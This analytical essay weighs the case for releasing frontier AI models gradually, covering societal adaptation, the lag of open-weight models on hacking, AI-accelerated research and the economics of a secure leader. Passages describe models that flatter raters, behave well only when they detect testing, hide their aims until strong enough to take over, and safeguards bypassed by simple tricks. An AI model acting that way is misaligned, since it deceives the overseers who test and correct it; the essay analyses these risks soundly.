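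His argument is about where effort does the most good. Suppose, to invent a number, there is a 70% chance that ordinary trial and error will be enough. If it is, developers would notice and fix the problems anyway, so extra research adds little. Extra research could make the difference between survival and extinction only in the other 30%. The example treats trial and error as either working or not, but most fields lie somewhere in between. Researchers can sometimes turn a problem they could face only once into one they can practise on. If people rarely solve hard technical problems without practice, this may help more than trying to solve them by theory alone.

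Trial and error can fail by hiding a fault instead of removing it. In the mild case of GPT-4o, users gave high ratings to answers that flattered them, so training on those ratings made the model more flattering while its test results improved. Millions more ratings of the same kind would not have helped. A model that behaved well only when it detected that people were checking its work would be much more dangerous, and its users' satisfaction would be little evidence that it was safe.

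Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, summarises their argument as saying that developers would fail to give a superintelligence the values they intended. It would want something alien, and keeping people alive would not be the most efficient way to get it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review, stresses that the "it" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, its developers might learn something useful. If a stronger one succeeded, nobody would be able to use the lesson. People in this debate call the first attempt with a system that strong the first critical try.

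On this argument, it matters little whether the developer sells the system, because a model capable of taking over could be dangerous as soon as its developer ran it, even in a laboratory. Releasing weaker models first would help only if their failures taught developers how to make the stronger one safe.

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) think the lessons of release might be learned without releasing. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, one critic writes that the book does not adequately address a strong argument that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. The critic suspects that the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives developers more than one try.

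Even if developers must get the first critical try right, they can still learn from work they do before it, which resolves part of the disagreement. Astronauts could not practise on the Moon before the first landing, but engineers could test the engines, fly the spacecraft in orbit and rehearse the approach. AI researchers can likewise train small models to deceive them, see which methods expose the deception, and repeat this with stronger models. This seems to be the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because it accepts their most alarming premise and still leaves developers plenty to work on.

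Rehearsals don't settle the matter, because a model might behave differently once it is able to take over. A model too weak to do so has good reason to behave well whatever its goals, so years of good behaviour would fit both a trustworthy model and one waiting until it was strong enough. There is already some evidence that models treat tests differently from real use. Williams and colleagues monitored the written reasoning of GPT-5.2 and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real ones. Noticing a test is very different from planning a takeover, but it makes good results from rehearsals less reassuring.

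Speed is another problem. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he expects "massive acceleration" and considers it the key challenge, though he disagrees with much of the book. If several generations of models passed in the time researchers need to understand one, the lessons would arrive too late to use. A secure lead would help because the developer could take time to study each model properly.

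The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is a better argument for experiments than for public release. Researchers can create a deceptive model on purpose, compare it with an honest one and repeat the test hundreds of times. Customers encounter only the faults a product happens to have, and they would have nothing to report if a model hid its aims well. A leading developer that wanted to learn about the dangers that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore study them mostly in its own laboratory. It would need public release mainly to find out what people do with a model.

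## Whether gradual release helps society adapt

OpenAI's second reason for releasing models is that people and institutions need time to adjust. This reason would apply even to a developer that could learn all it needed in its own laboratory. Adjusting involves several different tasks, and public release helps with some much more than others.

### What adapting involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given that the capability exists and certain people have it. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient. A company can protect itself in three ways without the AI developer's help. It can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training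 staff to recognise fraud and letting few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a break-in, for instance by keeping false documents among the real ones.

The paper describes adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, work out and compare possible responses, then put one into practice and measure whether it works. The first stage is better treated as two steps, noticing a capability and judging the risk, because it is easier to notice that a model can write convincing emails than to judge how much extra fraud will result.

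Release helps society most with noticing and judging harms. Outsiders can guess at a system's abilities from the computing power used to build it, even before it exists, and they can learn more from tests before release. But they can see where people use it and what goes wrong only after release. This matters more for AI than for smoking, because AI's role in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace.

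Carrying out a response is slow for reasons that have little to do with how AI is released. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments, businesses and often the public must agree on what to do, that institutions need money and expertise, and that some measures require several countries to act together. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Delay can also make the problem harder. If automation put many people out of work at once, the resulting unrest could be more difficult to deal with than the first job losses.

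People can therefore start the first step within days of a model's release, but they may need years to finish the last one. The paper recommends releasing frontier systems in stages because this would give society more time to adapt.

### What ChatGPT set off

ChatGPT is the best test so far of whether a release prompts institutions to act. OpenAI had been selling access to similar technology since 2020, but few people outside the field had paid attention.

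| Event | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI (January 2023) | 8 weeks |
| Google announces its own chatbot, Bard (February 2023) | 10 weeks |
| Italy's data protection authority orders a halt to ChatGPT (March 2023) | 4 months |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect (August 2023) | 8 months |
| Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (September 2023) | 10 months |
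| President Biden signs an executive order on AI (October 2023) | 11 months |
| The UK holds the first AI Safety Summit and sets up a national institute to test models (November 2023) | 11 months |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force (August 2024) | 20 months |
| The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply (August 2025) | 32 months |

Several governments responded to ChatGPT within a year of its release, but some of those responses didn't last. Italy lifted its block on ChatGPT after four weeks, once OpenAI had changed how it handled personal data, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but the European Parliament's June 2023 version added duties for the makers of foundation models, the kind of general model behind ChatGPT.

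By the time those duties applied, AI models had become more capable. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores the first version of GPT-4 at 126 on its capability index and GPT-5 at 150. That gap is about three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

Companies and investors responded faster than legislators, which probably shortened the time everyone else had to adapt. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, and Elon Musk launched a new developer, xAI, in July. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Google already had its own language models and the cost of training was falling. But Demis Hassabis, who runs the merged laboratory, blames ChatGPT for the commercial race that followed.

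ChatGPT's release had two opposing effects on how much time society had to prepare for powerful AI. If it made governments start preparing two years earlier than they would have, and brought powerful AI forward by one year, society would have gained a year. If those numbers were reversed, it would have lost a year. Nobody knows the real numbers, because we can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI can fairly say that the release alerted governments, but this doesn't establish that they ended up with more time.

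Schools can take years to adapt to a new AI tool. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the ban that May. Training teachers took much longer. RAND surveys found that 23% of US school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48% a year later. In 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, 54% of students told RAND that they used AI for school, but only 45% of principals said that their school or district had any policy or guidance on it.

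### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society has limited time to adapt to a dangerous capability because nobody can keep it from spreading forever. The most advanced models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly once one model has reached it. GPT-3 needed at least $4.6 million of computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to Bernardi and colleagues. As the cost falls, restrictions would have to cover more and more people, and would eventually become both invasive and useless.

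But the spread takes time. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. They might help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner says developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the point at which a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting when that will happen, so that preparation starts earlier.

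Researchers usually estimate the buffer by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

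The estimated lag is a little longer in hacking, which causes most of the worry. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, although the lag in hacking is usually the longer of the two. The tests differ too much to support a precise figure, but three to seven months is a reasonable current range.

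One head start for defenders has already ended. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders so they could find and fix flaws first. In mid-August Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. If they are right, the head start lasted a little under five months.

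That is shorter than Barry's estimate, but both may be correct. Mythos was not yet public six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release, so if Barry is right, GLM-5.3 still fell short of Mythos overall. An open model can acquire one dangerous skill before it catches up on the rest, and defenders have to plan for that skill.

All these estimates start when outsiders first learn of a capability, though Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lead gives people time to prepare only if they know what the leader has built. If a developer with a two-year lead announced each advance as it happened and kept the weights secure, society could have a buffer of about two years. If it said nothing for the first 20 months, the buffer would be four months, much as it is now.

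### Whether five months is enough

Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 that directly measured one part of society's response. When Firefox's developers repair a flaw in the browser, the repair becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study such repairs and work out how to attack people who did not have them yet. It produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Somebody had already found and assessed these flaws and written the repairs, so the remaining danger came from the delay in delivering them to users.

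In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people nicknamed Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that an attacker would still have to get a Firefox user to visit a malicious website. He also reads reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing software than before.

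He may be right about large technology companies, but smaller organisations have fewer people to do the work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Five months may be too short for a hospital even with perfect warning. Toner concedes this, and is pessimistic about a future in which several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also doubts that adaptation would help much against an AI system that escaped human control, because people have no experience of that kind of problem.

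### Release often, or develop slowly

The size of each jump in capability that the public faces depends on how often a developer releases models, while the time between new dangers depends on how fast the developer improves them. Suppose a developer's best private model improves by two points a month on a capability scale, roughly the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate that a four-month lag corresponded to eight points on its index. If the developer releases its best model every four months, the public faces a jump of eight points each time. If it releases every sixteen months, each jump is 32 points. After four years, the public has the same model either way, 96 points above where it started.

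Now suppose that the 96-point model is dangerous unless society has built new defences, and that any model of 72 points or more makes the danger obvious.

| Speed of training | Time between releases | Public's jump at each release | Warning before the 96-point model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 4 months | 8 points | 12 months |
| 2 points a month | 16 months | 32 points | None |
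| 1 point a month | 4 months | 4 points | 24 months |
| 1 point a month | 16 months | 16 points | 16 months |

In the second row, the developer goes from a 64-point model straight to the 96-point one, so the warning comes on the same day as the danger. Releasing more often while training at the same speed adds a year of warning. That benefit supports OpenAI's policy over building in secret. But if the defences take 18 months to build, only the developer that both trains slowly and releases often leaves enough time.

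In the last row, a developer that trains at half speed and seldom releases anything gives more warning than one that trains at full speed and releases every four months, even though the slower developer's jumps are twice as large. The exact figures depend on the release dates, but the general point holds regardless, because training at half speed doubles the time between one level of capability and the next, and no release schedule can do that. This is also why Scott Alexander complained more about OpenAI's speed than about the size of its steps.

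OpenAI's steps between releases have been small. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in between, and the largest step between consecutive releases was 4.0 points, which is smaller than the margin of error on each score.

People may not notice steps this small, which would weaken the first stage of adaptation. Frequent release also keeps only the average step small and doesn't ensure that any particular skill improves gradually. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.1 points more than GPT-5.4 overall, yet AISI counts GPT-5.5, along with Mythos Preview, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. A regulator watching the overall index would have missed that jump.

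### Telling people instead of giving them access

If adaptation depends on people knowing what AI can do, a developer might be able to tell them without releasing the model widely. Mythos Preview is some evidence that this can work, at least for the first step of adapting. Hardly anyone could use it, but according to AISI, its test results and those of GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to strengthen defences. People can also start adapting before a capability exists. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws in software.

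Published test results are less useful for judging how serious a risk is. For instance, the institute's simulated company networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. After Anthropic announced Mythos, outsiders who doubted the alarm had to rely on whatever evidence others had released. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) tried to compile it all. Lambert thinks that prominent people exaggerated the danger and that their language led the US government to see the model as a weapon. People could test his claim about the danger much better once they could download GLM-5.3 and try it themselves, as Epoch's researchers did with Firefox. Giving independent testers access before release would solve much of this problem without making the model available to everyone.

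A demonstration is more persuasive than a table of scores, much as Ilya Sutskever argued, but the developer chooses what to show. Five minutes can be enough to prove that a model can do a task once, but viewers learn little about how often it fails or how it handles confused instructions from ordinary users. They also can't try the model on their own problems. A head teacher who watches a model write an excellent essay learns that pupils could use it to cheat, but not whether it can mark the school's coursework fairly.

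In confidential briefings to governments, developers can include details too dangerous to publish. These briefings reach people who can fund defences and change the law, but not most of the people who have to carry out the work, such as hospital managers, software volunteers and local officials. Ministers may struggle to justify expensive precautions to voters who have seen no evidence of the danger. Briefings also cover only the developers who take part. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing new models' hacking abilities covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

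For some systems, these methods combined with gated access could achieve most of what general release does. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug-discovery tool, which few people need and which someone could also use to design poisons. It suggests society might license particular people to use or study such a system for everyone's benefit. Gated access could also suit a model whose main danger is hacking, because the defenders are a fairly small group and know what to look for.

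Chatbots in schools are a harder case. In 2022 OpenAI could have published results showing that its model wrote passable essays, demonstrated it to teachers and briefed education ministers. None of them would have learned how many pupils would hand in such essays, or that by 2025 about half of American teachers of English, maths and science would be using AI for their own work, because that depended on choices millions of people had yet to make. Developers and schools could still learn about such habits if an older model were on sale, but not how people would use abilities that only a private model had.

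## What a developer without rivals would gain and lose by releasing

Gradual release mostly benefits people outside the company that does it. A developer also considers its own interests when deciding whether to release its best model, and a secure lead changes those interests. Without rivals, it has fewer reasons to release the model, and some of its reasons to keep the model in-house become stronger.

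### What release earns and what it risks

The most obvious reason for a developer without rivals to keep selling is that computing power is expensive. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before offering shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the filing to count roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, against $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The money in hand would cover about a sixth of the commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new investors, and that would still be true if Anthropic had no competitors.

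Customers have been paying frontier AI companies more each year. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that these companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covers, it was growing eightfold a year.

A company without rivals can keep selling an older model. If it withholds a new one, it gives up only the extra money existing customers would pay for the improvement and the revenue from any new customers it would attract. The company would also keep collecting people's conversations with the older model, though it would not see how they used the newest abilities.

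A successful release improves a developer's reputation, which helps it hire researchers and raise money. A leading developer can get some of this benefit by publishing test results, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a release went badly, a lone developer would lose few customers, but politicians would know which company to regulate.

Lawsuits are a greater risk for a lone developer than for one of several, because a victim knows whom to sue. If five companies sell models that could have helped an attacker, the victim may struggle to show whose model did. Fear of liability can change what companies do before any court rules. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Still, courts can make a developer pay only for harm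 that somebody can trace to its model.

Selling a model also makes it easier to copy. In distillation, a company trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic tried to prevent this when it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026. If a request looked like distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and at first Anthropic didn't tell the user. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Anthropic was willing to give some customers a worse product to make its model harder to copy. A follower that can train on the leader's answers can skip much of the leader's research, so a lead may be secure only while the best model stays private.

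### Why models are becoming more valuable inside the company

A developer with enough chips can run copies of a model for its own researchers and for customers at the same time. But chips are scarce, so the two uses compete, and the better a model becomes at research, the more valuable each chip is when used for research.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed employee surveys and data on training compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the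 current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work could be smaller.

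METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check the main reasons for METR's estimate, but the redactions suggest Anthropic thinks even a description of its research would help competitors.

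*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how well the developer's methods use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

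Better methods come from researchers' work and the experiments they run. AI can speed up the work, but it doesn't supply more chips for experiments. If work and chips matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so they need ever more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times today, which she calls very uncertain but which is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

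People who use only public models would have trouble noticing the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could account for the public models alone. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and rules out that explanation. Anthropic has close rivals, so a developer can have this kind of private lead without a secure lead over its competitors.

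Li Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic says it directs its computing power from "a single, fungible pool". The chips it uses to serve customers could therefore be used for experiments instead. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its spending on computing power in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

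These figures also suggest that Anthropic would gain little by giving up its customers entirely. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power. If research already had 73% of the computing power, adding the 27% that serves customers would speed it up by only about 17%, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its next chips. A lone developer would do better to give its researchers the best model and keep selling an older one, particularly if the older one was cheaper to run.

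Competition may also make faster research more valuable to developers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A secure leader would have less to fear from slower research. It would still want the profits, cures or influence that better models might bring, but it could wait for them.

### What economic models add

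In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less than a competitive firm from the same invention, because the monopolist's new product takes sales from its old one. Suppose a lone developer earns 10 a month from its old model and would earn 14 from a new one. Releasing the new model would add only 4, while a newcomer that took over the whole market with the same model would gain all 14. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it gives a profit-seeking lone developer a reason to delay a release while its old model sells well.

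The replacement effect is strongest when the developer's lead is secure. If a rival might release the new model first, the developer stands to lose the 10 it already earns, so it has much more reason to release. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this point about monopolists threatened by new competitors. The effect is also weaker if new models attract new spending. Todd reports that revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which suggests that new models have attracted new spending so far, since companies that were only replacing their own products would not have grown that much.

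*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivals affect caution when teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. The teams share a level of enmity. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

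If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own safety and win. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can be completely safe.

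The model supports the view that rivals make self-interested developers less careful. But its race ends as soon as somebody builds the AI, and it doesn't include customers, prices or release dates. A secure leader in the model therefore has a reason to build carefully but none to sell what it has built.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly an economy should adopt a promising but risky technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't give it up. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, however few sectors have adopted it. A social planner, who weighs everyone's gains and losses, should therefore adopt it slowly at first and speed up later.

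In one of their examples, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology would also do more damage.

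Acemoglu and Lensman also model profit-seeking firms, which adopt too early because much of the damage would fall on other people and the firms count only their own share. Each sector has a single representative firm that keeps all the profit, so no firm is racing another. Removing a developer's rivals would therefore not remove this reason to adopt early.

Joshua Gans reverses their assumption about learning. In his main model, a planner can discover harm only by letting people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. This can justify releasing a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI model would bring society a benefit of 1 per period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it would also do damage of 4 per period. If the planner releases it to everyone, society loses 0.2 on average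 in the first period (a benefit of 1, minus 30% of 4).

That release reveals whether the model is harmful, and the planner can withdraw it if so. There is a 70% chance that the model is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the next period. If the planner values the next period at 90% of the present one, this chance is worth 0.63. The total gain is 0.43, so the planner should release the model.

Gans compares this with lab learning, in which a laboratory can find the harm without releasing the model. In the same example, testing for one period before deciding whether to release would be better than releasing at once if the tests caught more than about 75% of harmful models. Better private testing therefore weakens the argument for learning through release. But Gans points out that laboratories are better at finding direct effects than those that emerge as people change their behaviour, such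 as pupils losing motivation because AI makes assessment harder.

If nobody can undo a release, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one might still allow limited use to learn from it. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but users' anger over losing GPT-4o showed that this is harder in practice.

Gans also finds that investment in limiting harm can substitute for learning through use. Better defences make a release less dangerous but reduce how much society gains from discovering the danger early. This complicates OpenAI's description of resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment.

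Gans describes what a planner should do and does not predict what a company will do. A company could learn just as much from a release as a planner, but it would have less reason to withdraw the model afterwards if most of the harm fell on other people.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, combines revenue, harm, rivals and internal use. A developer has finished a model and decides each month whether to release it or wait. In the first month of waiting, its staff fix problems that would have cost the company 4 in lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Fixes in the second month save 2.5, those in the third 1.5 and those in the fourth 0.8. Each month of waiting also loses the company 1 in revenue.

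A developer with no rivals waits as long as the benefit of another month exceeds the loss, so it releases the model after three months. If a rival might release first, each month of waiting carries an additional expected loss of 2. This raises the total monthly loss from 1 to 3, so the developer waits only one month.

Finally, suppose a lone developer keeps its model private and uses the chips that would have served customers for research worth 1.2 a month. That is 0.2 more than the revenue it loses, so it gains from each month of waiting, even after its staff have fixed every problem.

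| Situation | Cost of another month's wait | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1 | Releases after three months |
| Close rival | 1 + 2 = 3 | Releases after one month |
| No rival, and research worth 1.2 a month | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | Never releases |
| Close rival, and research worth 1.2 a month | 1 + 2 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Releases after two months |

Losing its rival delays the developer's public release by two months if the model has no valuable internal use, and prevents the release altogether if it does. Competition can therefore matter much more once AI is good at research.

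The conclusion that the developer would never release the model depends on several assumptions, though. If research is worth less to a developer that no longer has to stay ahead, its value might fall to 0.8 a month. The developer would then lose 0.2 a month by waiting, and would release the model once another month saved less than that. A better model would also eventually take over the research. The developer would then lose 1 a month again by keeping the old model private and would probably release it, so the public would get every model one generation late.

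The replacement effect makes withholding easier. If an older model is still selling and the new one would add only 0.5 a month, research worth more than that is enough to keep the new one private. Lower liability encourages earlier release. If the developer had to bear only half the harm, waiting would save it 2, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.4. A lone developer would then wait two months instead of three (ignoring internal use), and one with a close rival would release immediately.

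The example also leaves out partial release, in which a company sells the model to fewer customers at a higher price. Each additional chip tends to add less to research than the last, so a lone developer would probably move chips from customers to researchers until another chip would be worth as much in either use. Some customers might still get the best model, but schools and small businesses could find it too expensive.

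### What each view predicts for a secure leader

OpenAI counts what society learns from a release as a benefit of iterative deployment. A developer without rivals that followed this reasoning would release its best models even when using the chips for research would be more profitable. It might wait longer to finish its safeguards, but it would release the models once the safeguards were ready.

If profit explains iterative deployment, a developer without rivals would still sell access to some model, because it has to pay for its chips. It would release its best model only if the extra revenue was worth more than the research displaced by serving customers. When models could do little research, the profit motive favoured release, so critics who stressed money and people who believed OpenAI's stated reasons would have predicted much the same behaviour. Their predictions diverge as internal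 use becomes more valuable.

If competition explains iterative deployment, a developer with a secure lead would wait longer before releasing models. In a moderate version of this view, rivals only speed up releases that would happen anyway. In a stronger version, a developer releases its best model only because someone else soon would, and it would stop releasing its best models if no one else could match them.

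| Explanation | What a secure leader would do with its best model | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and public benefit | Release it in small steps once safeguards are ready | The gap between private and public models grows for reasons other than safety |
| Profit | Sell it if that pays better than using the chips for research, perhaps at a high price | The leader repeatedly gives up large profits to release models more safely or widely |
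| Competition | Release it later, or not at all | Releases stay just as frequent and as close to the frontier when the lead grows |

A growing gap would be consistent with both a profit motive and a competitive one, so it would not show which was behind the company's releases. The behavior of a leader with plenty of spare chips would be more informative. Such a company would sell its best model if it wanted profit and the new revenue outweighed the risks of copying and lawsuits, but it would still hold that model back if it had released earlier ones only to keep up with rivals.

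These incentives suggest that a profit-seeking leader would keep selling AI but wait longer before selling its best model. Based on Anthropic's figures, it would probably lose more than it gained by ending sales altogether. The same seems true of general release of a model that doubles the speed of research, if that would also help followers catch up.

By contrast, Anthropic has promised to delay both development and release if it has a significant lead and has met its threshold for progress greatly accelerated by AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

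### What else could compel release or disclosure

Investors want growth, and their influence may increase as AI companies sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester expects them to demand predictable growth and profits. A lone developer could provide both by raising the price of an old model. Shareholders may be unable to insist on more, since Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Those who invested because they expected AI to improve AI might want more chips to go to research.

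Selling shares forces more disclosure. Anthropic had to publish its accounts, which let Gan calculate how little of the company's computing power serves paying customers. Over several years, such accounts could show a developer moving its resources away from serving the public, though they don't reveal what a private model can do.

Customers would have little power over a company without rivals. A large bank could ask for a contract that guarantees early access to new models, but the developer could refuse, and the bank would have no better supplier. Foreign governments might choose a weaker Chinese model to avoid depending on an American company. The Stimson Center raised this possibility after the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

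The government can also delay or reverse a release. According to the Stimson Center, an executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies can examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before public release. Ten days later, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, the White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model, that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found compliance so complicated that it withdrew both models entirely, although later versions of Fable have since reached the public.

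Screening of this kind can delay a release by a month, but it can't make a developer release a model. It may even encourage a developer without rivals to keep a model private, since only released models have to pass. In the worked example, a developer waiting a month for screening would lose 1 in revenue, while one that uses its model only for research would lose nothing.

The European Union's AI Act creates a similar incentive not to release, because most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market. A regulator's power to remove a model from that market doesn't threaten a company that hasn't released the model there. The Act can still cover some internal use, such as using a model to provide a service to people in Europe, but it has an exemption for research.

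California goes further on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and may not punish employees who warn of grave dangers. A developer without rivals would have to comply even if it released nothing new. But the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so schools and companies would learn little about coming AI systems.

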